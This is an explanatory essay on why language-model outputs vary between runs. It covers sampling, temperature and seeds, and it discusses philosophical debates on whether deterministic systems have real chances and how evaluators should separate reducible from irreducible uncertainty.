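# Irreducible unpredictability in AI systems and how evaluations should report it

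## How a language model produces an output, and what there is to predict

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer a request rather than continue it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading the results. People who send one of these systems the same request twice often get two different replies. Sometimes only the wording differs, but sometimes one reply is correct and the other is wrong, or an agent looks up a customer's order the first time and hands the case to a human the second time.

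This variation is a particular problem for people who test AI systems, because others will use their results to judge how a system will behave later. If the system might do something else on a second attempt, the tester needs to know how often that would happen and whether they could have predicted it with better information about the system. Much of the variation enters at one identifiable point in text generation.

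### One step of generation

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model generates one token at each step, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which stay fixed when people use the model. At each step, the program combines the weights with the text so far, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to produce a list of numbers that represents that text. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own list of weights. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant specific to the token. The result is the token's score, or logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial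 on variability in AI agents, gives a toy example in which the text's list is (1.0, 0.5), the list for the token "lookup_order" is (2.0, 1.0) and the constant is zero, so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The steps so far involve no chance, so the same weights, text and arithmetic produce the same logits. Some training methods switch off parts of the network at random, but the software normally disables this after training.

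Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. For a token with logit z_i in a vocabulary of K tokens, it gives the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The exponential makes every entry positive, and dividing by the total makes the entries sum to 1. The user or developer sets the temperature, T. A low temperature widens the differences between logits and gives nearly all the probability to the most likely token, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four candidate actions, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these logits fixed, the leading candidate has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2. The probability of the last candidate, which denies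 the customer's request, rises from 0.001 at temperature 0.5 to 0.079 at temperature 2.

The program must then choose a token. It can always take the most likely one, a rule known as greedy decoding, which needs no randomness. Users usually select this rule by setting the temperature to zero, which the software treats as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. Otherwise, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

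### A token worked by hand

Suppose a model answers the question "Is 91 a prime number?" with a single token, and that only two candidates matter: "No", with a logit of 2, and "Yes", with a logit of 1. (91 is 7 × 13, so "No" is correct.) The gap between the scores of the two likeliest tokens is the logit margin, here 1. With only two candidates, the softmax depends on nothing but the margin and the temperature:

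P("No") = 1 / [1 + exp(−margin / T)]

At temperature 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, so "No" has a probability of 1/1.368 = 0.731 and "Yes" has the remaining 0.269. At temperature 0.5, exp(−2) is 0.135, which gives "No" 0.881 and "Yes" 0.119.

To draw a token, the program in effect lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "No" covers 0 to 0.731 and "Yes" covers the rest. The program then takes a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. If the number is 0.80, the program selects "Yes" at temperature 1, and the model gives the wrong answer. At temperature 0.5, "No" covers 0 to 0.881, so the same number selects "No".

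The number 0.80 comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose outputs look random. A toy version multiplies a two-digit starting number, called the seed, by 21, adds 7, and reads the last two digits of the result as hundredths. Seed 13 gives 13 × 21 + 7 = 280, so the first draw is 0.80. Feeding 80 back in gives 1,687, so the second is 0.87, and the next two are 0.34 and 0.21. Seed 14 gives 301, so its first draw is 0.01, which selects "No" at either temperature. Real generators use far larger numbers and mix them far better, but anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can still compute every draw.

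The toy version has a hundred possible seeds, from 00 to 99, and each produces a different one of the hundred possible first draws, from 0.00 to 0.99. At temperature 1, 74 of those draws fall below 0.731, so the model answers "No" for 74 seeds and "Yes" for the other 26. The seed determines the answer before the model starts, but a person who does not know the seed can do no better than predict "No" and be wrong about a quarter of the time.

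The same reasoning extends from one token to a whole reply. Hydari and Iqbal imagine two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text and random number generators in the same state. The copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and select the same token. Both append that token to their text, so their texts still match and the argument repeats for every later token. The tutorial includes a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, gives both generators the same seed and checks that forty sampled tokens match.

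The argument holds only if the logits are equal at every step, which is harder to ensure on a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers let users set a seed but promise only a best effort at repeatability. Even greedy decoding may not repeat exactly, because small differences in computer arithmetic also cause variation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns testers in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that outputs still vary at temperature zero.

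### Why developers do not simply remove the draw

Greedy decoding makes a model more repeatable without making it more correct. If the logits in the example were swapped, so that "Yes" scored 2 and "No" scored 1, greedy decoding would give the wrong answer every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would give the right answer, "No", in 27 percent of attempts.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most likely text, because it maximises only the probability of the next token. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A. If the most likely continuation after A has a probability of 0.5, the full text has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If B has a continuation with a probability of 0.9, the text starting with B is more likely, at 0.4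 × 0.9 = 0.36.

One weakness of sampling is that, at any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* assumes that implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step. Over 500 steps, the chance of drawing at least one is then 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1. The paper also claims that one such token derails everything after it, because the model conditions on its own output. But the calculation shows only that an implausible token is almost certain to appear. Whether the text recovers depends on the model and on where the token falls.

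Developers commonly limit the problem by cutting off the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, k = 2 would leave two actions with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24, and the action that denies the request could no longer occur. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept changes from step to step. The temperature can vary too. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes earlier work in which a method predicts a suitable temperature for each request or each token. Reproducing an output requires all of these settings as well as the seed.

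### The text, the outcome and the rate

Someone who asks whether a model is predictable may want to predict its exact text, whether one attempt will succeed, or what share of many repeated attempts will succeed. Some of these are much harder to predict than others.

Without the seed, the exact wording of a reply is almost impossible to predict. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of only 20 tokens. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those sequences are gibberish that no model would ever produce. But even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.95 at every step of a 200-token reply, the reply made up entirely of those tokens would have a probability of 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

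Success is often easier to forecast than the exact text, because many texts count as the same answer. A model might explain in a thousand different ways that 91 is divisible by 7, and all of them would be correct. If nearly all of its probable replies are correct, an observer can be almost sure of success without knowing what the words will be. In the one-token example at temperature 1, by contrast, the observer's best forecast is "No", which is wrong 27 percent of the time.

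The rate of an outcome can be easy to predict even when each single outcome is not. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads will lie between 49 and 51 percent in about 95 of every 100 such series. Yet nobody without special information can call the next toss correctly more than half the time, even after watching the first 10,000.

The one-token model behaves the same way when each attempt gets a fresh seed. Over 1,000 attempts, the share of correct answers will usually fall between 70 and 76 percent. An observer who did not know the logits could estimate the rate from these attempts, and could halve the uncertainty by collecting four times as many. Uncertainty about the rate is called estimation uncertainty. Residual unpredictability is the uncertainty about the next answer that would remain even if the observer knew the rate exactly. It is greatest when the rate is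 50 percent and zero when the rate is 0 or 100 percent.

A known success rate can be used to forecast the results of a group of attempts. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives an example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. If an agent succeeds in 75 percent of attempts, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the rate stays the same. The rate may change if the developer updates the model or a user phrases the request differently.

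### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the results. Each attempt by the system at an item is a trial. A scorer marks each trial, usually as a success or a failure, and the evaluator averages the marks into a reported score. Anthropic calls an item a "task", while Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses the term "sample", which can be confused with the sampling of tokens.

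One question in a computer security example from UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect asks which attributes to set on cookies for strong security. The reference answer is "secure samesite and httponly", but a correct reply may use other words, so a language model grades it. The grader is the model under test unless the evaluator names a different one. The grading can therefore vary from run to run, as well as the replies. Another example avoids this by having a simple program check whether an agent's answer contains a text string that the agent had to find on a computer.

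Two systems can have the same average success rate but differ in how predictable they are. Suppose both average 70 percent on ten items. One always succeeds on the same seven items and always fails on the other three, so it scores exactly 70 percent on every run, and anyone who has learned which items it fails can predict every trial. The other has a 70 percent chance of success on each item. No item is easier for it than another, so an observer can't learn which ones it will fail, and its score will be from 50 to 90 percent in roughly 92 runs out of 100.

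An evaluator who runs each item once and counts seven successes cannot tell which of these systems was tested. Real systems tend to lie between the two extremes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on one task and 50 percent on another. Evaluators can tell the systems apart by running each item repeatedly, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to do so and to document the number of trials they chose.

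In the prime number example, an observer who knows the program and the logits expects "No" with 73 percent probability, but becomes certain of "Yes" after learning that the seed is 13. This raises two questions. The first is whether the unpredictability of real systems always comes from not knowing something that could be looked up or computed, or whether some of it would remain even with full knowledge. The second is more practical: what evaluators should report about outcomes that nobody can yet predict, since the people who rely on a result will not know the seeds of the system's future runs.

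## Whether a deterministic system can have real chances

In the prime number example, the 73 percent probability of "No" seems to measure only the observer's ignorance of the seed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took this view of all probability in an 1814 essay. He imagined an intellect, later called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could carry out any calculation. It could work out the entire future and past, and would have no use for probability. Laplace thought people need probability only because they know some of the relevant facts but not others.

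The argument depends on determinism, the claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. *Determinism and Chance* (Loewer, 2001) sets out the reasoning that if the laws and the initial state of the universe entail every fact, no further fact is left for a probability to describe. Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the laws and the initial state, already knows how a coin will land, so anyone who gives heads a probability of one half can only be describing their own ignorance.

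Whether this is right depends on what "probability" means. A credence is a person's degree of belief, while an objective chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Both sides agree that people in a deterministic world could have credences between 0 and 1. Compatibilists think such a world could also contain objective chances between 0 and 1, and incompatibilists think it could not.

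The laws of physics may not be deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that in standard quantum mechanics, some measurements have two possible results, each with a probability of 0.5, and the result does not reveal a state the particle was already in. But Loewer points out that other versions of quantum theory are deterministic. Whether a deterministic system can have real chances matters for AI systems either way, because engineers design computers so that, hardware noise aside, a program with the same inputs goes through the same steps, whatever the individual particles do.

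### Unpredictable, random and chancy

A deterministic process has a fixed future, but it is unpredictable to anyone who lacks its exact state, a good model of it or enough computing power to work that future out. A process that involves chance can also be easy to predict. Eagle's *Probability and Randomness* describes someone who rolls two dice repeatedly, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. If dice rolls are a matter of chance, so is every entry in the list, but a person who always bets on 0 will win 35 times out of 36 on average.

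Eagle also separates two meanings of "random". A random process is one whose outcomes have chances between 0 and 1, while a random product is a disorderly sequence, whatever produced it. A random process can produce an orderly sequence, as when a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that chance belongs to processes rather than outcomes. For example, a coin that landed heads by chance looks exactly like one that someone placed heads up.

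A pseudorandom number generator involves no chance, but its output looks disorderly. Eagle explains that a sequence is pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm can tell it apart from a truly random one. The sequence still has a pattern, because a short program generates it, so it fails a stricter test that the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed and Alonzo Church made precise. An endless sequence of outcomes passes only if no computable rule for choosing when to bet could improve a gambler's success rate. A gambler who knows the seed could follow such a rule by running a copy of the generator and betting only when the next draw is favourable.

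In earlier work, Eagle proposed that randomness is unpredictability, which he explained in terms of credence. By that standard, a chatbot's reply may be random for the user but not for an operator who has logged the seed. This definition fits how people talk about such systems, but it leaves open whether the user's uncertainty corresponds to any objective chance.

### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) gave the debate about chance most of its structure. Lewis starts with a coin toss at noon. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, and knows nothing else relevant, should have a credence of 50 percent in heads. If this person then learns that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but remains sure that the chance is 50 percent, Lewis thinks the credence should still be 50 percent, because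 past tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness reports after noon that the coin landed heads, the credence should rise to nearly 100 percent, even though the chance just before the toss was 50 percent.

Lewis summarised these judgements in a rule that he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

C is the credence function of a reasonable person before any evidence arrives, A is the outcome, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any other admissible evidence compatible with X. Evidence is admissible if it affects a person's credence in the outcome only by affecting their credence about the outcome's chance. Lewis offers no full definition, but he suggests that all facts about history up to the time in question are normally admissible, including every detail of the coin and the tosser, however hard to discover.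 The witness's report is inadmissible because it reveals the result.

The principle also covers people who are unsure of the chance. Lewis imagines someone with 27 percent credence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent. This person's credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62 percent. An evaluator who is unsure of a model's success rate can forecast the next trial in the same way. Once a person is certain of the chance, further admissible evidence does not change their forecast of the outcome, and Lewis calls this remaining uncertainty "resilient".

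Chances change with time. Lewis describes a visitor who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 percent at the start, 26 percent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 percent at 11:45. The visitor reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 percent, because the past can no longer turn out differently.

### Why determinism seems to leave only 0 and 1

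Suppose the world is deterministic and, at noon, a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The laws and the complete history of the world up to noon are both admissible evidence. Together they entail how the coin will land, so a person who knew them should be certain of the result. But the Principal Principle would require that person to have a credence of 50 percent in heads. If the principle and this account of admissibility are correct, the chance must have been 0 or 1. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis asked how chance could be reconciled with determinism and answered that "it can't be done". He did not conclude that real coins lack chances, because he thought the actual world was indeterministic. Air resistance, for example, depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance.

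The argument applies to a language model. The software stores the seed before the model starts, so the seed is a historical fact and therefore admissible. If the chance of a correct answer were 70 percent, a person who had used the seed to compute that the answer would be wrong would still need 70 percent credence that it would be right, which is absurd.

Jonathan Schaffer defended the same conclusion in 2007, using the argument from credence and two others. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out these arguments and replies to them. In the argument about possibility, Schaffer holds that if an outcome has some chance of happening, there must be a possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now in which it happens. Under determinism, the laws and history allow only one future, so every other outcome has a chance of 0. In the argument about laws, he requires the laws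 and history to entail the value of every chance, but deterministic laws entail only what will happen.

Karl Popper also thought that chance and determinism were incompatible, but he understood chance as a propensity, the strength of a situation's tendency to produce an outcome. This account applies naturally to single cases, since a radioactive atom can have a certain tendency to decay this year even if no other atom like it exists. In a deterministic world, however, the laws guarantee a single outcome for each complete situation, and Loewer points out that the situation's propensity to produce that outcome must then be 1.

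A defender of propensities could describe the situation only as "this model with some seed" and give that kind of situation a 70 percent tendency to produce the right answer. But the same trial is also an instance of "this model with seed 13", which has a tendency of 0 to produce it. If a propensity is supposed to bring about the outcome of this particular trial, the fuller description is the better one to use. Popper accepted that determinists could not believe in objective probabilities, and held that the success of probabilistic physics counted against determinism. Loewer replies that deterministic laws with suitable initial conditions would produce the same observations.

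### Chances from laws and levels

Loewer thinks incompatibilism leads to a paradox. Physicists explain why an ice cube melts in warm water with classical statistical mechanics, which adds probabilities to deterministic laws of motion. Those laws allow some arrangements of the molecules in which the ice cube would grow, but such arrangements are extremely improbable. If this probability were only somebody's credence, it could not explain why the ice melts, since what people believe does not make ice melt. Nor could it explain why "ice melts in warm water" counts as a law. So the theory seems to need an objective probability, which incompatibilists say cannot exist if the laws are deterministic.

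Loewer's solution uses Lewis's own later account of laws, on which the laws are the theorems of whichever description of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. A complete list of the results of a million coin tosses would be informative but not simple. The statement that the tosses are independent and have a probability of one half is simple, and it fits the results better than other equally simple statements. For the whole universe, Loewer adds to the laws of motion a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic states in which the universe could have begun, given that it began highly ordered. The probabilities are objective because they belong to the best description. They are compatible with the deterministic laws because they concern the universe's initial state, not how it moves from one state to the next.

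Schaffer objects, as Glynn reports it, that the laws of motion together with the exact initial state would be a much more informative description, because they entail every detail of history. Glynn replies that this description would leave out something important, because it would not state what happens, or with what probability, in situations of a general kind, such as a cross between two pea plants that each carry certain genes. Similarly, a log that lists a model's answer for each seed without a summary settles every individual case, but the reader has to count the entries to learn the success rate. It is much less clear whether a probability's usefulness as a summary is enough to make it a chance.

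Glynn's own defence starts from the laws of genetics. If two pea plants each carry one gene for round and one for wrinkled peas, and one for yellow and one for green, Mendel's laws give their offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. In a deterministic world, the fundamental laws and the exact positions of the particles would give the same offspring a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn argues that these numbers do not contradict each other, because chance is relative to a level of description as well as to a time. He can therefore accept that chances must follow from laws, since Mendel's laws are laws too.

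This changes the argument from credence. Glynn argues that knowledge of every particle is inadmissible relative to the genetic chance because, like the report of Lewis's witness, it bears on the outcome in ways that do not go through that chance. There is some independent support for questioning this part of Lewis's theory. In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Meacham (2005) notes that philosophers disagree about what admissible evidence should be, and argues that the theory conflicts with the chances of statistical mechanics. Briggs goes further in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, arguing that Lewis's core views are compatible with deterministic chances that guide credence.

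An incompatibilist can still object that Glynn keeps the word "chance" but gives up what distinguished chance from credence. On Lewis's account, no amount of information about the past could improve on the chance as a forecast. If more detailed information can improve on Glynn's chances, they resemble the credences of someone who lacks that information. Glynn has to answer that the genetic probability is still part of a law and still supports predictions and explanations about crosses in general, even when someone has better information about a particular plant.

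Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that the probabilities in theories such as statistical mechanics are of a third, objective kind, distinct from both chance and credence, which he calls counterfactual probability. Their role in explanations is to convey information about what would have happened in other circumstances.

### What a thing can do

Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance* (also the title of Glynn's paper), agrees with Schaffer that the accounts of Loewer and Glynn fail, but not that every such account must. He notes that in ordinary language it sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads when tossed but has no chance of landing heads. He therefore proposes that an outcome has a chance above 0 exactly when it can happen.

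What a thing can do depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Eagle, who does not know Finnish, can speak it given how his larynx works, but not given his schooling. Similarly, a coin can land heads given its shape and the way people toss it, but may be unable to given the exact state of the universe and the laws of physics. Discussing determinism makes the second set of facts relevant, which is why incompatibilism, the view that determinism rules out chance, seems obvious in such discussions but strange in a casino. Eagle thinks this also removes Loewer's paradox. In a conversation where incompatibilism is true, the fundamental laws are under discussion. Those laws permit ice to grow in warm water, so it is hard to maintain in the same conversation that the melting of ice in warm water is a law.

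Eagle denies that the position makes chance subjective. Once the speaker has settled which facts to hold fixed, whether an outcome is compatible with them is an objective matter. A greater limitation is that his principle only separates chances of 0 and 1 from those in between. It can support the claim that a model has some chance of answering correctly, but it does not explain why that chance is 70 percent and not 20.

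### Stable frequencies from a spun wheel

The method of arbitrary functions, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré applied to roulette, offers an explanation for the size of such numbers. It shows how a deterministic device can produce nearly the same frequencies for almost everyone who uses it. The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the idea in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003).

Suppose a wheel's rim is divided into ten identical pairs of sectors, with white covering 70 percent of each pair and black 30 percent. Friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, such that the number of turns it makes is the square of its starting speed in turns per second. A starting speed of 5 gives 25 turns, and 6 gives 36. The starting speed therefore determines which colour stops at the pointer.

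If the starting speed increases gradually from 5 to 6, the wheel makes 11 more turns. Each turn carries ten pairs of sectors past the pointer, so the result goes through white and black 110 times. Each pair corresponds to a range of speeds about a hundredth of a turn per second wide, and about 70 percent of the speeds in each range lead to white.

People do not always spin the wheel equally fast. The method is called "arbitrary" because the curve showing how often a person uses each speed can have almost any shape. If the curve is reasonably smooth, it is nearly flat across a range as narrow as a hundredth of a turn per second. About 70 percent of the spins within each range then end on white, so the same is true of all the spins together. If the pointer starts at the beginning of a white sector, a person who spins at between 5 and 6 turns per second, with speeds steadily more common toward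 6, will get white 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent if speeds are steadily more common toward 5.

The result depends on the curve being smooth. A machine that always starts the wheel at 5.003 turns per second, give or take a thousandth, will get white every time. If its setting changes to 5.008, it will get black every time.

Critics point out that the method needs a spread of starting speeds before it can produce a frequency of colours. It therefore does not derive probability from determinism alone, and someone still has to explain what the spread is. The defender's best answer is that this explanation hardly matters, because so many different spreads give the same result. The 70 percent then depends mostly on the wheel and only weakly on how people spin it. But it describes spins in general, and anyone who could measure the speed of the next spin accurately enough would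 still know its colour in advance.

### Seventy correct seeds and one stored seed

The positions are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose the model in the prime number example assigns a probability of 0.70 to the correct answer, "No", and uses the toy generator with seeds from 00 to 99. A first draw from 0.00 to 0.69 produces "No", so the model is right for 70 seeds and wrong for 30. The software has already stored a seed, but nobody has looked at it. The operator later reads the seed, which is 13. Seed 13 gives a first draw of 0.80, so the model will answer "Yes" and be wrong.

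All sides can agree about credence. Before the operator looks at the seed, a person with no reason to favour some seeds over others should have 70 percent credence that the model will answer correctly. Afterwards, a person who can do the calculation should have 0 percent. All sides can also agree that the model is right for exactly 70 of the 100 seeds, which is a mathematical fact about the program. They disagree about whether this trial also has a 70 percent chance of producing a correct answer.

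| Position | Chance of a correct answer before anyone sees the seed | After the operator reveals seed 13 | Is the 70 percent a fact about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | No chance, only a credence of 0.70 | No chance, only a credence of 0 | The count of seeds is, but the probability measures ignorance |
| Lewis and Schaffer | 0, though nobody knows it yet | 0 | The count is, but it is not the chance of success in this trial |
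| Popper | 0, since seed 13 can produce only "Yes" | 0 | Only an indeterministic set-up could have this propensity |
| Loewer | 0.70, if the world's initial distribution makes the seeds equally probable | 0, given the new information | It is a fact about the world's best description, applied to the model and the source of its seeds |
| Glynn | 0.70 at a level that leaves out the seed, and 0 at the fundamental level | Both values stay the same, but credence follows the 0 | Yes, if a law at the higher level covers the model |
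| Eagle | Some chance, in view of the model and question alone | None, in view of the seed as well | Yes, relative to the facts held fixed, but his principle does not supply the number |
| Poincaré and Strevens | 0.70 for trials of this kind | Still 0.70 for the kind, though this trial will fail | Yes, together with the generator and a smooth spread of seeds |
| Lyon | A counterfactual probability of 0.70, which is not a chance | The seed settles the answer, and the 0.70 still describes the alternatives | Yes, about how the answer would vary with other seeds |

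Glynn's position has a difficulty here that it does not have with peas. Mendel's laws cover an enormous number of organisms, while the 70 percent concerns one program and one question. That figure supports predictions about further trials, as laws do, but it is far from obvious that the best description of the world would include it.

Whether the outcome of a trial is chancy also depends on when the software chooses the seed. Suppose it takes the seed from a physical device that is truly indeterministic and makes all 100 seeds equally likely. Lewis could then accept that the chance of a correct answer is 70 percent until the device produces the seed. Once the software has stored the seed, the rest of the computation can go only one way, so the chance is 0 or 1 even if nobody has looked. The same is true in the labyrinth after the visitor has taken the last branch.

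The generator behaves somewhat like the wheel. Raising the toy seed by 1 moves the first draw by 0.21, so the wrong answers are scattered among the right ones. The model is wrong for 6 of the 20 seeds from 0 to 19 (3, 4, 8, 9, 13 and 18). A person who chooses seeds over a wide range, without knowing which ones succeed, will see a success rate near 70 percent. But programmers often type a favourite number. The model always succeeds with seed 0, for which the first draw is 0.07, and always fails with seed 42, for which it is 0.89.

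### What this means for an evaluator

Most of an evaluator's work is the same on every position. The expected number of successes in 1,000 trials with fresh, evenly spread seeds is still 700, and estimating the rate takes the same number of trials. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* makes a similar point about road safety. An incompatibilist can accept that roundabouts make accidents less likely, perhaps by treating this as a claim about epistemic probability (probability relative to someone's evidence). Likewise, a developer who raises the number of successful seeds from 70 to 80 has improved the model, whether or not its success rate is a chance.

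The dispute does affect what it means to say that a model "has a 70 percent chance" of success. An incompatibilist would call this false of any trial with a stored seed, while a compatibilist would call it incomplete until the evaluator explains which facts are held fixed and how the software chooses its seeds. All sides can accept the statement that the model succeeded in 70 percent of trials with fresh seeds, so that wording is safer.

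Compatibilism does not show that the unpredictability is irreducible. Loewer and Glynn both allow an outcome to have a 70 percent chance even when other facts settle it, but on both accounts a person who learns those facts should stop using the 70 percent to forecast that trial. So even if deterministic chances are real, whether an outcome can be predicted depends on what the observer can find out and compute.

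## What makes uncertainty reducible or irreducible

Engineers distinguished reducible from irreducible uncertainty long before anyone evaluated AI systems. A bridge designer, for example, does not know the exact strength of the steel or the strongest wind of the next fifty years. Engineers call such uncertainty epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge, if more knowledge would reduce it, and aleatory or aleatoric, meaning "relating to chance", if it would not.

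According to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), aleatory uncertainty remains even under perfect knowledge, because intrinsic randomness governs the outcome. On that reading, a deterministic program has no aleatory uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) instead make the distinction depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility.

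### A coin before and after someone measures its launch

Suppose a coin leaves the hand heads up, spends half a second in the air and lands flat. If it turns 20 times a second, it makes ten full turns and lands heads up. At 21 turns a second, it makes ten and a half turns and lands tails up. People can't control their tosses that finely, so an observer who hasn't measured the launch can do no better than give heads a 50 percent probability.

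A second observer films the launch and measures the rotation to within 0.1 turns per second either way. Over half a second, the error is 0.05 turns either way. The result changes between heads and tails every half-turn, so the observer is unsure only when the coin comes within 0.05 turns of a change, which happens in about one toss in five. In the other four, the observer knows the result before the coin lands. A camera ten times as precise would leave the observer unsure in one toss in fifty.

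Two observers can classify uncertainty about the same coin toss differently because they use different models. One model contains only the long-run rate of heads, while the other contains the coin's rotation and time in the air. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin whose physical state is known to illustrate a point it credits to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the labels reducible and irreducible are unambiguous only within a model of analysis. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also treats the boundary between them as the analyst's choice.

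*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model for many practical sources of uncertainty, but argues that this view has clear limits in fundamental physics. If some quantum measurements are truly indeterministic, no richer model will predict their outcomes. A language model that draws its tokens with a stored seed is more like a coin toss, which a richer model could predict.

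Labeling uncertainty as reducible or irreducible can change the numbers an analyst publishes. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time in English and 50 percent of the time in Welsh, and half of its requests come in each language. An evaluator who treats the language as random will report a success rate of 70 percent. Another, who treats it as a fact about the customer that nobody has checked yet, will report 70 percent with bounds of 50 and 90. Their data are identical, but the second report makes the system look less well understood. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can mislead readers in this way about the bounds on a probability. In earthquake forecasting, a review by the US National Academies calls the separation's dependence on the chosen model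 undesirable and questions whether analysts need the separation at all.

### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers apply the same two terms to the predictions of trained models and define them with formulas. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on the uncertainty of language-model agents, lists seven schools of thought and shows that some of their definitions contradict each other.

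In one of their examples, a learner has concluded that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but does not know which. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree will call the learner's uncertainty maximal, because one hypothesis predicts heads with certainty and the other predicts tails. Researchers who count the remaining hypotheses will call it nearly minimal, because the learner has ruled out every other kind of coin. Others measure how closely the case resembles the training data, so they cannot answer without knowing what those data were.

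The definitions of aleatoric uncertainty differ on whether it includes the error of a model that is too simple. Suppose an output is exactly the square of the input, and a researcher observes the inputs −1, 0 and 1 equally often, getting outputs of 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat, at a height of 2/3, and its mean squared error is 2/9. More observations at these inputs will not reduce this error, although a curve would fit perfectly.

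One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in a chosen class would still make with unlimited data. If the class is straight lines, the whole 0.22 is aleatoric. Another school defines it as the spread of the outputs at each input, which is zero here. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the choice matters because a practitioner who labels the error aleatoric may not look for a better model. The better model is obvious when the data lie on a curve, but nobody knows in advance whether a richer model would predict a chatbot's mistakes. An evaluator who calls the remaining error irreducible is therefore guessing about predictors that nobody has tried.

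The formulas also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. A common one takes the average of many candidate models' individual uncertainties as the aleatoric part and the models' disagreement as the epistemic part. Kirchhof and colleagues report an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* adds that this was true of all twelve methods tested. The "aleatoric" estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the "epistemic" ones, and the "epistemic" estimates predicted noise in human labels just as well as the "aleatoric" ones.

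These correlations do not prove that the two concepts are the same, since difficult inputs could be both noisy and unfamiliar. Kirchhof and colleagues borrow a better argument from Hüllermeier and colleagues. A learner that has little information about a case also has little information about how noisy the case is, so its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty includes some epistemic uncertainty.

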